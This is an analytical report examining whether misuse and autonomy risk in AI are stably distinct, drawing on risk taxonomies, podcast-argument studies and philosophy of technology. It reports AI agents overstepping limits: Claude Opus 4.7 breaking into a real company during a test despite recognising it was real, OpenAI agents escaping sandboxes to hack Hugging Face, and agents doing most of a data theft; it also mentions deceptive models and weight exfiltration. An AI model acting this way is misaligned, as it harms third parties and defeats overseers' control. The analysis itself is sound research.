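# Misuse and Autonomy in AI Risk: Does the Distinction Hold?

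## The two categories and what a stable distinction requires

Researchers commonly divide the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into misuse and autonomy risk. Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to cause harm intentionally, for example by committing fraud, launching a cyberattack or making a weapon. Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system's own choices cause harm that neither its developers nor its users intended. Researchers usually explain autonomy risk by misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. The distinction reflects an older argument over whether the danger of a technology comes from the technology or from the people who use it.

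In this report, the developer trains and releases an AI system, and the user gives it instructions. Sometimes there is also a deployer, a company that builds a product on the developer's system for users. A simple chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an AI agent works towards a goal in steps, running commands or opening web pages and using each result to choose the next step. A person gives the agent this goal, which we can call a delegated goal, and leaves the means to the agent. In a set of test runs that the American AI company Anthropic examined in September 2026, its Claude models alternated between written reasoning and actions for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time, with no human turn in between.

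Two thefts from 2026 show how the headings work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how criminals suspected of being affiliated with the extortion collective ShinyHunters broke into a company that sells software over the internet and from there extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

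*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the other theft, which happened during a safety test. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.7 to break into the network of a fictional firm and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the fictional firm happened to share its name with a real company's web domain. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model recognised at some point in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

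The two events would look much alike on the victims' computers. We call the first misuse because the criminals wanted the data, and the second autonomy because nobody wanted it, including Anthropic and the partner that built the test. If a hacker had entered the real company's name as the target, the same commands would have counted as misuse. The autonomy label is awkward, though, because Anthropic did want Claude to break into something, just not the real company's systems.

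### From accidents to misalignment

The term "autonomy" was paired with misuse fairly late. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach in the field. They defined misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, such as faking video to cause political disruption. They defined accidents as harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and crashing.

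They thought the two categories left out a great deal. Both focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed, but the causes often go back much further. Their main example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. Better vision software would not have changed their reasons for doing so. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

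So Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective. Structural risk is harm produced by incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single actor at fault. Their example was one reading of the First World War, in which the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but Europe's interlocking railway timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. In practice, a risk is structural if changing the behaviour of any one person or organisation would leave the level of risk about the same.

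Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and co-wrote its longer scheme, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out four areas of risk.

- Misuse: "The user intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm", and does so "against the intent of the developer".
- Misalignment: "The AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer."
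- Mistakes: the system produces "a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm", but it "did not know that the outputs would lead to harmful consequences" of a kind the developer had not intended.
- Structural risks: harms that arise when several people, AI systems or organisations interact, and that "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", the alignment of a single system or its safety controls.

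Shah and colleagues divide what the 2019 scheme called accidents into misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm, and mistakes, where it does so unknowingly. They use "knowingly" much more broadly than people usually do. In their sense, a system knows about a harm if the harm has an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict and that must therefore lie in the system itself or in its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned, although few people would say that it knows what it is doing. An assistant that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has only made a mistake, because nobody had told it about the funeral.

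Zwetsloot and Dafoe judged misuse by ethics, but Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment by "the intent of the developer", so a harm the developer welcomed would fit neither definition. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, instead divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk according to who or what "bears primary responsibility". They summarise misalignment as a system pursuing outcomes that conflict with human values, whatever its developers intended. They treat accidents as something that makes every other risk worse.

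None of these authors claims that the categories are fully separate. Grey and Segerie write that most real risks combine several causes. Shah and colleagues say their list "is not a categorization", since the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They divided the areas by asking which actor, if any, has bad intent, because different adversaries call for different safeguards. Some critics would drop the categories altogether.

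### Who intended the harm, and who carried it out

One problem with the popular division is that it combines the question of who acted with the question of who intended harm. For example, Anthropic (2025) limited a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models to threats "caused largely by model actions", a criterion about who acted. It also excluded threats in which "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role", a criterion about who intended harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) files sabotage under the heading "autonomy threat model", which gives the combined idea a short name.

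The shortcut does no damage when the two answers go together, as they often do. But the answers can diverge, and agents make this easy. Treating the two questions separately gives four combinations.

| | A person carried out the harmful act | An AI system carried out the harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| **A person intended the harm** | A fraudster imitates a relative's voice with AI and makes the phone call | Extortionists pick the targets and their AI agents steal the data |
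| **No person intended the harm** | A cook puts glue on a pizza because an AI system passed on a joke as serious advice | Claude Opus 4.7, set to attack a fictional firm, breaks into a real one |

Everyone would call the fraudster's phone call misuse, and the break-in by Claude Opus 4.7 is the sort of event "autonomy" brings to mind. The extortionists' agents are harder to classify. Someone who sorts by intention will say misuse, while someone who sorts by who did the work may well say that an autonomous system robbed 200 companies. Both have the facts right. The advice to put glue on pizza fits neither category, though Shah and colleagues, who give the example, count it as a mistake.

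The rows of the table concern the intentions of people only. Whether an AI system can itself intend a harm is a separate matter, and it affects how one reads the largest attempt to code these things systematically. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, present a database, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), of 1,725 risks that they extracted from 74 published frameworks. They coded 1,480 of the risks by cause, and they kept the causing entity and the intent in separate fields. (A third field records whether the risk arises before or after deployment.)

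The coders classified the entity by whether a risk comes from a decision or action by humans, by an AI system, or by "other", which covers human-AI interaction and unclear sources. They classified the intent by whether the harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. That definition does not specify whose goal it is, so an AI system that deceives its overseers to get something can count as an intentional cause even if no person meant harm.

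The results are nearly even. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the coded risks to AI systems, 38% to humans (37% elsewhere in the article) and 21% to "other". They code 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, which leaves about 30% where the original framework did not make the intent clear. The 42% is not the share of autonomy risk, because the totals for entity and intent do not show how the two combine. From these totals alone, human-caused, intentional risks could make up anywhere from none to 35% of the entries. The percentages also reflect how often authors have written about a risk, not its likelihood or severity, which the database does not estimate.

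Slattery and colleagues acknowledge the simplification. They note that many risks emerge from human decisions and AI behaviour together, and that the frameworks they collected rarely offered a theory of how the two interact. They also observe that many of those frameworks let their categories overlap to cover more ground.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative applies the same coding to harms that have already happened, using reports from the public AI Incident Database. About half of the incidents are classified as intentionally caused, and the largest group falls under malicious actors, mostly for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. These proportions are rough because an AI model classifies the reports and people submit them voluntarily. Deepfake scams may be more likely to be reported, since their victims have a reason to complain, whereas an agent that quietly exceeds its instructions may go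 unnoticed. In the Claude incidents of 2026, neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had detected the intrusion.

### Four tests of a stable distinction

Untidy borders do not by themselves sink a distinction. Day shades into night, and the words remain useful. To say whether misuse and autonomy differ in a way that holds up, one needs a standard, and the one used from here on has four parts. It is this text's own; none of the researchers above proposed it. A distinction is stable if it is:

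1. exclusive: no case falls on both sides;
2. exhaustive: no case falls on neither side;
3. unchanged by redescription: the verdict stays the same when someone describes the case differently or looks at it from another party's side;
4. useful for action: the verdict tells us something about what to do.

The two categories are exclusive if no single harm meets both definitions. A long story can contain one harm of each kind, and the categories can still be exclusive. If a burglar crashes the getaway car, the burglary and the crash are separate harms, and theft is still distinct from bad driving. Shah and colleagues describe a possible counterexample, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, out of the developer's computers. They call this a combination of misuse and misalignment. It could also be described as two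 contributions to one theft, each with its own label. Whether the case counts against exclusivity depends on which description is better.

Whether the division is exhaustive depends on what it was supposed to cover. A reasonable range is every harm in which an AI system's output or action is among the causes, which already includes the glue on the pizza and many of the structural cases. Whether the two categories cover that range also depends on how they are defined. Suppose a military laboratory builds a system to black out a neighbouring country, and it does. Under Shah and colleagues' wording, this is neither misuse nor misalignment, because nothing went against the developer's intent. It is clearly misuse under the plainer definition, which is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about.

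Anthropic's own incidents are a partial example of how redescription can change a verdict. In July 2026 Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, because the models had been working under a false statement about their surroundings. In September it attributed the same events to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. In the terms of Shah and colleagues, the incidents had moved from something like a mistake towards misalignment. But the company had also run new experiments in the meantime. For instance, when its researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A verdict should change when the evidence does, so the test flags only verdicts that change while the facts stay the same.

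Changing whose intentions count can have the same effect. A company might build a system for identifying dissidents and sell it to a police ministry, which uses it for that purpose. The company and the ministry would see the product working normally, while the dissidents would see harm that somebody set out to do with an AI system. A definition can avoid this problem by specifying whose intentions count, as Shah and colleagues do by choosing the developer's, but that choice then needs a defence.

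The distinction must also be useful because the other three requirements are too easy to satisfy. Sorting AI harms by whether they began on a weekday or a weekend, Greenwich time, would put every harm in exactly one category, whatever the observer's viewpoint, but it wouldn't help anyone prevent the next harm. The categories of misuse and accident do offer some guidance. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed, the first directs attention to the motives, incentives and access of a malicious person, and the second to the patience, competence and caution of an engineer. The Uber crash suggests that this guidance can be wrong, since more competent engineers under the same pressure might have switched off the same brake.

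## The claim that the danger lies in people, not in AI systems

Some people think that one of the two categories is nearly empty. In their view AI systems are tools, and what others call autonomy is really somebody's malice or carelessness. In the middle of a wave of public alarm about AI, Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, wrote of being more worried about "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

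1. AI systems are tools and have no will of their own.
2. A tool does harm only through human decisions.
3. So the danger of AI originates with the people who use it.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, has stated the first premise several times. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, an interview with Issues in Science and Technology, Li said that tools "don't have independent values". Li later told PBS (2025), "No technology will by itself do good or bad."

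Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate, according to The Decoder. The cleverest person in a company does not automatically become its boss, and some people want power much more than others do. A system could therefore be very intelligent and have no interest in ruling anyone.

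An older defence, made in a Fortune commentary (2023), was that AI was far from being able to choose a goal and plan the steps towards it, and that it had no independent access to critical infrastructure. The point about planning is out of date, since agents now carry out intrusions lasting many hours. The first premise therefore has to rest on AI lacking a will rather than the ability.

The second premise is meant to cover cases where an AI system surprises everyone, because somebody still built the system, switched it on and gave it access to whatever it damaged. In July 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed the sandboxes, the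 sealed environments that should have contained the agents, for being "leaky and horribly designed". Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that the cause was above all "bad engineering practices". Jordan said chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get.

Neither of them reaches the third step. LeCun blames the people who designed the sandboxes, and Jordan blames the people who ran the experiments. Forlini reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the hack the "responsibility of OpenAI management". Li, too, concludes from the tool premise that developers and those who govern the technology must act responsibly. All four trace the danger to people, but mostly to those who make AI systems.

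The argument is stronger if its conclusion is about people in general rather than users. But it then no longer shows that the danger is misuse, which requires someone to intend the harm. Jordan says that OpenAI encouraged its agents to do whatever they wanted, but neither Jordan nor LeCun accuses anyone there of wanting Hugging Face hacked. If they are right about the engineering, the hack was an avoidable failure by a developer. It could still be an example of autonomy risk, because a badly designed sandbox explains how the agents got out but not why they attacked what they found.

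### How podcast guests argue for it

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the reasoning behind opinions like these in the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with guests including many AI researchers and executives. They used all but two of the first 493 episodes, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026.

Language models did most of the reading. They first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. A DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model then separately split each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and settled on a final one. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. About three quarters of the conclusions needed premises that the guest never stated, so the models supplied them.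 The result was 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

The models next grouped arguments that shared the same causal reasoning, and the researchers sorted the groups under broader questions. One question was whether the risk is human misuse or autonomous AI agency. Eight guests argued that it is misuse. Their shared reasoning, which is nearly the same as the argument above, was that AI systems are tools without independent will, that their harms come from human decisions they enable or amplify, and that the danger to civilisation therefore originates with misuse. Four guests made the related argument that the real danger of AI is that it will worsen existing problems such as bias, fraud and inequality, and that catastrophe from superhuman AI is speculative or far off.

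Under this question, the pessimists also talked mostly about people, rather than arguing that AI systems have something like a will. Seven guests feared that a few companies or governments would control powerful AI and use it to monitor and subjugate everyone else. Three feared that AI would make destructive weapons cheap enough for anyone who wanted to cause as much harm as possible. Others worried about politicians who do not understand the technology, armed robots, or developers who release models openly before anyone can control them. Koçak and colleagues write that the two sides partly share a concern about human actors but differ over whether misuse "displaces or compounds" the risk from autonomous systems. Someone can accept these fears about dictators and terrorists and still think that AI systems are dangerous on their own.

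Twelve guests challenged the first premise directly on the separate question of whether developers can engineer an AI system's motives and keep it under control. They argued that a very capable system with the wrong goal would protect itself and gather resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal, and that it would push humanity aside in the process. Five guests gave an answer like LeCun's, that the desire to dominate comes from natural selection and that AI, which people design, need not have it. This does not fully answer the objection, because a system could seize a data centre without any urge to dominate if it had a goal and could work out that more computers would help.

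To find the source of such disputes, the models paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different guest. They classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. In these pairs they looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two guests settled their other differences. On average, 40% of the root disagreements were about causal claims, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about value judgements. Forecasts made up only about 11% of the premises, so their share of the root disagreements was more than twice as large. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from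 a failure.

This is mildly encouraging, since evidence can change a forecast more easily than a value. However, the percentages cover the whole debate on existential risk, and the researchers do not report separate figures for the question about misuse.

The study has other limits. Eight guests on one host's podcast can't show how common the view is among experts. All the episodes came out before the Hugging Face hack, which might have changed some minds. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked them against summaries written by language models, not against the conversations themselves. They did not check the later pairing and grouping. The researchers acknowledge that the questions used to organise the groups reflect their own interpretation.

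Values are the hardest to extract, because guests left more than 40% of their value judgements unspoken and the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues answer that an earlier project, in which opposing experts debated AI risk for months, also found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts. This makes the general finding more believable but does not confirm the exact percentages.

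### Three readings of the claim

Part of the difficulty is that "the danger lies in people" can mean at least three things:

- The causal reading: no AI system does harm without a human decision somewhere among the causes.
- The moral reading: only human beings can be to blame for the harm.
- The predictive reading: restraining users is what reduces the harm.

The causal reading is true of almost everything people build. When Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company during a safety test, people had trained the model, written the test and left the internet connection open. But no malicious user was involved, so restraining users would not have helped. The predictive reading therefore does not follow from the causal one, and neither does the moral reading. We blame a thief even though a manager's decision to hire him is among the causes of the theft. Likewise, even if a human decision lay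 behind everything an AI system does, that would not prove that the system could never deserve blame.

Suppose instead that the moral reading is true. Harm could still occur without a person among its causes. Lightning, for example, deserves no blame but can kill someone without any human decision. The moral reading also doesn't settle how best to prevent harm. When a dog bites a child, we blame the owner, but muzzling the dog may be a more effective way to prevent another bite.

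The predictive reading could be true even if the other two were false. If criminals caused ninety-nine of every hundred harms involving AI, checking who uses the systems might be the best policy, even if no human decision led to the hundredth harm and the AI system somehow deserved the blame for it.

People who make the claim often move between these readings. Franzen is mainly saying where we should direct our worry, which is close to the predictive reading. LeCun's remark about the sandboxes is causal, and Bessent's is about responsibility. Zhao (2025) reports Li's position that AI "is, and will remain, a tool", which is a forecast, and that the steering wheel "must always be in human hands", which is a demand. Nobody would need to make that demand if AI could only ever be a tool in the relevant sense.

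The predictive reading needs evidence about what prevents harm, though it can look certain because the causal reading is so hard to deny. The incident reports described earlier provide some of this evidence, but they do not compare safeguards. Even if every harm came from a malicious user, the easiest place to stop it might not be with the user.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a related but more careful claim in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that one usually cannot tell whether an AI model is safe by examining the model alone, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on what someone does with it.

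Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask a colleague to look at a document. The harmful part is the web page or the file, which the model never sees. To refuse all phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Biological weapons raise a similar problem, since most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask are about general laboratory work. Disinformation does not require false statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false ones. A propagandist could ask a model for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards.

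They apply the argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. Even within misuse, they allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They withdrew another example, intimate images made without consent, after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture agreed. They added, however, that refusing to make any nude images is an acceptable tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails is not.

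They do not claim that users are the whole problem. Their preferred defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which protect the target whoever wrote the message. They also hold that developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of the bad ones. Their argument supports shifting attention away from the model, but much of that attention goes to protecting targets rather than to the attacker.

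The argument depends on the model lacking information about what its work is for. A commenter on the essay observed that this is hard to reconcile with companies' promises of human-level AI, since a system as intelligent as a person ought to be able to work out what another person is using it for. The objection is stronger for agents, because an agent that performs most of an attack has much more of the context than a chatbot that writes one email. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that testers should watch for AI that could automate an entire attack, from gathering information to hiding the traces, and the extortionists' agents described earlier came close to doing so. Attackers can still divide the work among separate sessions or pretend to have permission, so a model will often be unable to identify misuse, but the original argument depends on a stronger claim than that.

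In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor defend the phishing argument again and respond to the idea of giving models more context. They argue that a model that knew a lot about its user could better judge the user's intentions, but it would break the basic computer security rule that a program should have only the access it needs, and it would give thieves more personal data to steal.

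In "AI as Normal Technology", "normal" means that AI is a technology comparable to electricity, not something like a separate species, as the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard summarises it. The essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we do not yet know whether the true risk is zero and that further research could tell us. It compares this to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement today could rule it out.

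Narayanan and Kapoor are doubtful because organisations give new systems power gradually. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paper clips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had gained enough power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They add that many defences against misuse, such as hardening critical infrastructure, would also work against a misaligned system.

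They are more concerned about job losses, mass surveillance, inequality and the decline of democracy. They write that these risks come from "people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests". This wording resembles the popular claim, but the people in question need not be malicious. A company that replaces its staff with software may intend no harm, and much of what they describe is structural risk.

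In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), O'Keefe replied to the 2024 essay that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made exceptions and said that training models to refuse was not useless, so the two sides differ mostly over how many exceptions there are. A later critic, oliviahelens, suspects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the 2025 essay is popular because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

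Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raises a more serious challenge. He says AI systems have told lies that neither their instructions nor their training called for. Prospect magazine contrasts him with Narayanan and Kapoor, but they accept that leading models have shown some deception, so the two sides disagree about whether developers will catch it in time.

The break-ins by Claude Opus 4.7 happened in the sort of early test that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. The test revealed a fault before anything catastrophic happened, as they would predict. But gradual testing protects people less well when the tests can do harm, as this one did.

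### What each premise needs

The first premise supports the conclusion only if "will" means something that AI systems lack and would need in order to be dangerous. If it means conscious desire, AI systems may well lack it, but a system could choose a harmful way to reach a delegated goal without desiring anything. If "will" means choosing actions that nobody asked for, its absence would be more reassuring, but researchers would have to establish that absence by observing what AI agents do. Kokotajlo's examples, if he has described them correctly, are evidence that some AI agents do choose such actions.

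The second premise must refer to a human decision reasonably close to the harm, because if any decision counted, however remote, the premise would be true of every bridge collapse. The person who decided must also have been able to foresee the result, or at least to prevent it. The premise also relies on the neutrality thesis, the view that technologies carry no moral values and only their uses can be good or bad. Margaryan, in *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool*, accepts the first premise but still worries that people will come to depend on these tools and the logic built into them, and lose some of their privacy and independence as a result. If a tool affects which decisions people make, tracing a harm to a decision does not show that the tool played no part in the harm.

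Singling out users requires a justification, since developers make so many of the relevant decisions. The conclusion is also useful as advice only if someone can restrain users. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a company that keeps its model on its own computers can monitor what customers do and suspend their accounts. It loses that power over anyone who downloads a copy, so how far users can be restrained depends partly on how the developer chose to release the model.

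## Whether artifacts carry values and politics

The neutrality thesis has more supporters outside philosophy than inside it. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who reportedly compared technology to a hammer that can build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry extends the thesis to algorithms, and notes that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. Most philosophers of technology disagree, usually citing things that look good or bad in themselves, such as sea walls or the gas chambers of the Holocaust. If Chomsky and Fry are right, a tool is not to blame for a harm that can be traced to somebody's decision, but if they are wrong, the tool may need scrutiny even when a criminal used it.

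### Pitt's defence of neutrality

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, gave the thesis its fullest defence in a chapter of *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, edited by Kroes and Verbeek (2014). The chapter takes its title, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", from a National Rifle Association bumper sticker. It is about artifacts, which are objects that people make on purpose to do something. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument like this:

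1. An artifact can embody a value, in more than a trivial sense, only if people can identify the value empirically from the artifact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. So artifacts either embody no values or embody them only trivially.

Pitt defines a value as the endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates someone to act. A bridge endorses nothing, so it is a poor candidate for having values. To support the second premise, Pitt imagines the blueprint of an overpass whose designer supposedly wanted to keep certain people off the road below. One number on the blueprint gives the height of the bridge and another the depth of the roadbed. Pitt sees no principled reason to call the first number a prejudice and the second engineering. Pitt adds that inspecting the finished bridge reveals only bricks and stone, not values.

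Pitt also asks whose values an artifact would contain. The president of Virginia Tech may see the football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while the players see a route to a professional career and the students see everything they love about the university.

Pitt concedes that artifacts embody values in a trivial sense. Builders who choose a cheaper way of casting a concrete ceiling have weighed money against safety, and in a sense the ceiling embodies their choice. But the same is true of anything that results from a human decision, and a large project involves so many decisions by so many people that Pitt considers it uninformative to say the result has values in it. Pitt also accepts that people rarely kill without guns, knives, poison, cars or other means, but still holds the person responsible.

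### Do values have to be visible?

Miller rejects both premises. Miller argues that the first confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. Pitt's definition also makes it very hard for an object to have a value, whatever the evidence. Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether artifacts can have values.

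Miller then gives two kinds of counterexample. In the first, a blind woman who collects archery memorabilia may value excellence in archery without being able to recognise a good archer, but the archer is still excellent. The second is the city bench with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. Many passers-by never realise what the bars are for. Miller thinks such designs work so well partly because people don't notice them, whereas a law with the same aim would probably meet opposition.

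Heyndels rejects both replies. The collector might recognise a good archer by the way the archer talks or by the time between shots, and even if she could not, other people could. Someone who cannot program will never find out from the source code whether the social network X boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer might. The bench shows only that some values are hard to identify. To refute the first premise, Miller would need an artifact with a value that nobody could identify, but offers none.

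Heyndels seems right about this, but that doesn't establish the premise. Pitt never explains who has to be able to identify the value, so it is hard to say what would count against the premise. The second premise is the better one to criticize.

Miller also has several replies to that argument. Some designers write their values down, as the makers of a computer game for teaching girls to program did when they listed autonomy and gender equity in their design documents. A road sign that warns of danger serves safety through its shape and reflective surface as well as its message, while a flashing sign that distracted drivers would not serve safety. People can also disagree about what the stadium means without its meaning being purely subjective. A five-dollar bill, for example, is money only because people generally believe it is, but it keeps its value even if one person doubts it.

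Under Miller's principle, an artifact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, certain physical features are required to perform that function effectively, and there is no other reasonable justification for those features. Miller offers these conditions as jointly sufficient, so an artifact that doesn't meet all three might still embody a value in some other way.

A kitchen knife fails the test because cutting is not a value-laden function and a sharp edge can be justified in many ways. A sea dike passes because it protects people from drowning, it has to be high and solid to do so, and hardly anyone would pile up that much earth along a coast for another reason.

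The divided bench is a harder case. Keeping homeless people from sleeping on it is certainly value-laden, and requires the bars. But a bar between two seats can also be an armrest, which helps older people stand up. That explanation looks weak if the bars are too high to lean on, but if they are ordinary armrests, the principle doesn't settle the case. We would have to find out why the city chose that bench. Miller would accept this, since Miller thinks we often discover values by asking for the reasons behind an odd feature. But it makes Pitt partly right, because we can't tell which values the bench carries just by looking at it.

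### What an artifact is for

Heyndels thinks Miller's replies to the second premise also fail as they stand. A defender of neutrality can agree that a warning needs paint and metal, and that some signs convey it better than others, but still insist that the paint and metal are neutral with respect to the message. As long as both sides treat an artifact merely as matter, Pitt has the stronger argument.

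Heyndels argues that it is a mistake to treat artifacts as merely physical objects. A hammer can malfunction, but its mass and shape alone can't establish that it is broken. We also have to know what it is for. Artifacts therefore have functions as well as physical properties, and researchers identify functions empirically all the time. Biologists work out what a heart does and why animals have one, and historians use documents to establish what a builder was trying to achieve. Heyndels concludes that if an artifact's purpose is morally good or bad, and people mostly use it for that purpose, we have empirical grounds for saying that it embodies a value. Pitt's second premise would then be false.

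Pitt could answer that a historian who uncovers a builder's bad intention has found a value in the builder, not in the building. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes address this in their chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's volume. On their account, an artifact embodies a value if its designed properties can contribute to that value, and can do so because somebody designed it for that purpose. Intention alone is not enough. If engineers design a pacemaker to save lives but do it so badly that it is likely to kill the patient, we may admire their intentions but have no reason to admire the pacemaker. Our ability to judge the two separately suggests that the value of the device is not just the value held by its makers.

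They also explain why the knife and the dike differ. A knife cuts bread, and bread may keep somebody healthy, but health is not part of the knife's function. Similarly, a museum can use a hygrometer to protect valuable paintings, but the hygrometer's function is only to measure humidity. A dike's function is to protect against flooding, which is hard to tell apart from safety, and people want safety for its own sake.

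An embodied value may never produce the intended result, so Van de Poel and Kroes distinguish the value designers intend, the value the artifact embodies and the value its users realise in practice. For example, a speed bump on a racing track does not calm traffic, although engineers designed speed bumps to do that.

This account depends heavily on the designer. Klenk objects that it cannot allow an artifact's values to change, and prefers to explain embodied values through affordances. Heyndels replies by counting users' purposes too. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not mean dynamite for killing people, but its usefulness for killing helps explain why people kept making it.

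Heyndels also allows for functions that nobody intended. In 2009 two people posted a video of an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. Presumably nobody at HP designed it to do that, but Heyndels would still say that the camera went against fairness, because it contributed to a wider pattern of inequality. Including unintended functions is useful, but it weakens the claim. Almost any product contributes to some wider pattern, so a critic has to show that the contribution is real and harmful.

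Heyndels formulates the neutrality thesis as the claim that artifacts cannot embody values, so a single counterexample would refute it, and the dike seems to be one. This does not imply that every artifact carries a moral value. A hammer may well be as neutral as Chomsky thinks, and it remains open whether an AI system is more like the hammer or the dike.

Miller answers Pitt's remaining charge, triviality, by pointing out that artifacts last. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people at a manageable cost, but to do so now the city would have to dig up much of the network and move water pipes and cables. Most decisions are easier to reverse. People may have to live with a preference built into an artifact long after everyone has stopped agreeing with it.

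### Bridges, harvesters and bombs

The political theorist Langdon Winner was less interested in moral values than in power. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), he uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and describes two ways an artifact can be political. The design of a device or system can settle an issue in a community, or a technology can require, or at least favour, a particular arrangement of power.

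The famous example of the first kind is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York City. Robert Moses, who built many of the region's roads and parks between the 1920s and the 1970s, put up about two hundred of them. Some left as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too little for the twelve-foot buses. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses wanted to reserve the roads for white car owners and keep out poor and black people, who mostly used public transport. One effect was to limit their access to Jones Beach, a public park Moses had created.

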